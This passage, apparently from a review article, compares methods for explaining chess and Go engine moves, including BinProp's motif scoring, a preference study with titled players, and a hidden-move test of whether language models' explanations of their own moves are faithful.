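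Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, a difference Δ of 56 percentage points. BinProp rejects a motif if Δ is at most 1 point. If an existing motif also holds in more than 70 per cent of the winning positions where a new one holds, BinProp keeps only the one with the larger Δ. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and some boards where the motif failed.

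To explain a particular move, BinProp checks how often each motif is true on the four positives and false on the four negatives. The lower of these two shares is the motif's fit, and BinProp ranks motifs by Δ times fit. This favours broad motifs. In Opus 5's collection, a material lead has a Δ of 48.4 points, and enemy pieces tied to passive defence have a Δ of 6.6. Even if the material lead has a fit of 0.5 and passive defence has a fit of 1, the material lead ranks first, with a score of 24.2 against 6.6.

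The researchers repeated the procedure for Go, with KataGo in place of Stockfish. The Go results, unlike the chess results, concern an AlphaZero-style engine. The table shows the average scores of five of the eight models on 100 test positions for each game.

| Model | Chess, direct request | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct request | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
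| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |

All eight models improved in both games. In chess, their average rose from 7.9 to 23.5 per cent, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain was small enough to be due to chance. The Go motifs included estimates of territory based on nearby stones and a comparison of how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties.

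The comparison favours BinProp because it let models test their ideas on 200,000 rated positions, while the direct request gave them only eight boards. It isn't clear that the feedback loop helps. In shorter runs with similar amounts of text, Fable 5 scored 16.0 per cent when it proposed motifs without feedback and 10.5 per cent with the full loop, though other models did better with the loop. The check against the eight boards matters more. When motifs were ranked by Δ alone, without this check, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8 to 1.6 per cent.

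The absolute scores are also low. Random guessing on each board would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35 per cent, more than any model achieved in chess or Go. This comparison favours guessing, which can give different answers on nearly identical boards, as a real motif rarely does. If a motif had an even chance of being right on all of a group or wrong on all of it, its lowest accuracy would average only 12.5 per cent. BinProp's motifs are clearly more general than those from a direct request, but a typical one still fails on many of the boards it should separate.

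Press and Golubev also scored the earlier methods, using Fable 5 as the language model. Concept-guided comments scored 5.1 per cent and engine-guided plans at most 2.8 per cent. It is unfair to judge the plans by these scores, because a plan can explain how to answer the opponent's replies without mentioning any lasting property of the board.

### From programs to sentences

The score is for a motif's program, not the sentences readers see. After scoring, a script records which part of the program returned true and which board facts it used, and the model GPT-5.6 Sol turns this record into readable text.

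This matters most for Fable 5, which has the highest chess score. Nineteen of its 20 motifs combine several ideas. One of them holds if there is any of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, as long as certain conditions on material and safety are also met. A reader may see only the king attack, but the score measures how well the whole combination generalises, and the king attack alone might do much worse.

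Press and Golubev also apply their Go motifs to AlphaGo's move 37. They follow the move and KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives for eight plies each, and show three motifs that hold after move 37 but not after the others. Because the comparison uses only one line per move and there are many motifs to choose from, some motifs could fit by chance. Even if the motifs are accurate, they describe the lines in this comparison, not what AlphaGo computed in 2016.

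### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp with those from the direct request. In each question they saw two positions and two explanations by the same model, without the methods' names or scores, and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better.

The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the study doesn't establish a preference. When two players judged the same question, they made the same choice only 63 per cent of the time.

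On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp was 74.6 per cent, but with only 71 choices the interval is even wider, from 48.4 to 94.7. Leaving out questions with split answers also tends to exaggerate any preference, because the shares on those questions are close to 50 per cent.

There is slightly better evidence that players prefer higher-scoring explanations, whichever method produced them. On questions with at least 75 per cent agreement, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4 per cent of the time (interval 51.4 to 84.0).

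### Recovering a hidden move

A vague explanation might fit many moves equally well. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tests for this by hiding the move and having a language model guess it from the position and the explanation. The explanations in the study come from language models explaining their own moves, not from chess engines.

GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. Parfenova removed the names of moves from the explanations and gave the remaining text to a second model, the decoder. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered its own earlier move in 37.9 to 39.8 per cent of cases, depending on the style of explanation, but named the puzzle's correct move in only 5.6 to 9.1 per cent. This gap is to be expected, because GPT-4.1-mini had found the correct move in fewer than 10 per cent of the puzzles. Most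 of its explanations were therefore for wrong moves, and many were for illegal ones.

Parfenova ran other decoders on 50 of the puzzles with different information, and the recovery rate for the model's own move fell below 10 per cent.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B recovers the move | Qwen3-32B recovers the move |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
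| Position and explanation with the move hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanations help mainly because they contain the answer. Once the move is hidden, they add little beyond the position itself, and the small gains could be due to chance. Those gains may also come partly from leaks, since this level of masking left words about pawn promotion in more than half of a sample of 60 explanations.

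The decoders' weak chess also limits the test, since a strong player might recover the move from the same text. The much higher rate for GPT-4.1-mini is hard to interpret because the model may simply choose the same move again when it sees the same position. The position-only control would measure how often this happens, but Parfenova reports it only for the other two decoders.

In a separate test, she had the model Qwen2.5-32B rank all the legal moves in 50 puzzles. It placed the correct move among its top three in 42 per cent of the puzzles when given only the position, and in 26 per cent when she added a short explanation from an unrelated puzzle. A fluent explanation can therefore affect a model's choice even when it has nothing to do with the position.

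Even perfect recovery would not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a text can identify a move exactly without having influenced the choice. Parfenova therefore treats recovery as an indirect, behavioural sign of faithfulness, not as evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

### Four properties of a written explanation

These studies measure different properties, and an explanation can have one without the others.

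| Property | What it requires | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| True of the position | The claims hold on the board | Hebbar and colleagues, with chess programs; Kim and colleagues, with human judges |
| General | The idea separates good outcomes from bad ones on new boards | Press and Golubev, with held-out positions |
| Persuasive | Knowledgeable readers find it a good explanation | Press and Golubev, with 15 titled players; Kim and colleagues, with ratings of relevance and completeness |
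| Faithful | It matches the process that produced the move | None of them for an engine; Parfenova tested an indirect sign of it for language models |

Cui and colleagues measured something else again, which is whether a player can act on the explanation.

An agent can choose a move because of a mistake, so a faithful explanation of the move may include a false claim about the position. David Wu suspects that KataGo miscounts the liberties of rings. If he is right, it may leave a ring undefended because its network treats three liberties as six. "The group has six liberties" would then be close to the network's reason, but a program that checked the claim against the board would reject it. The program would accept "The group has three liberties", even though that explanation would make KataGo's move harder to understand.
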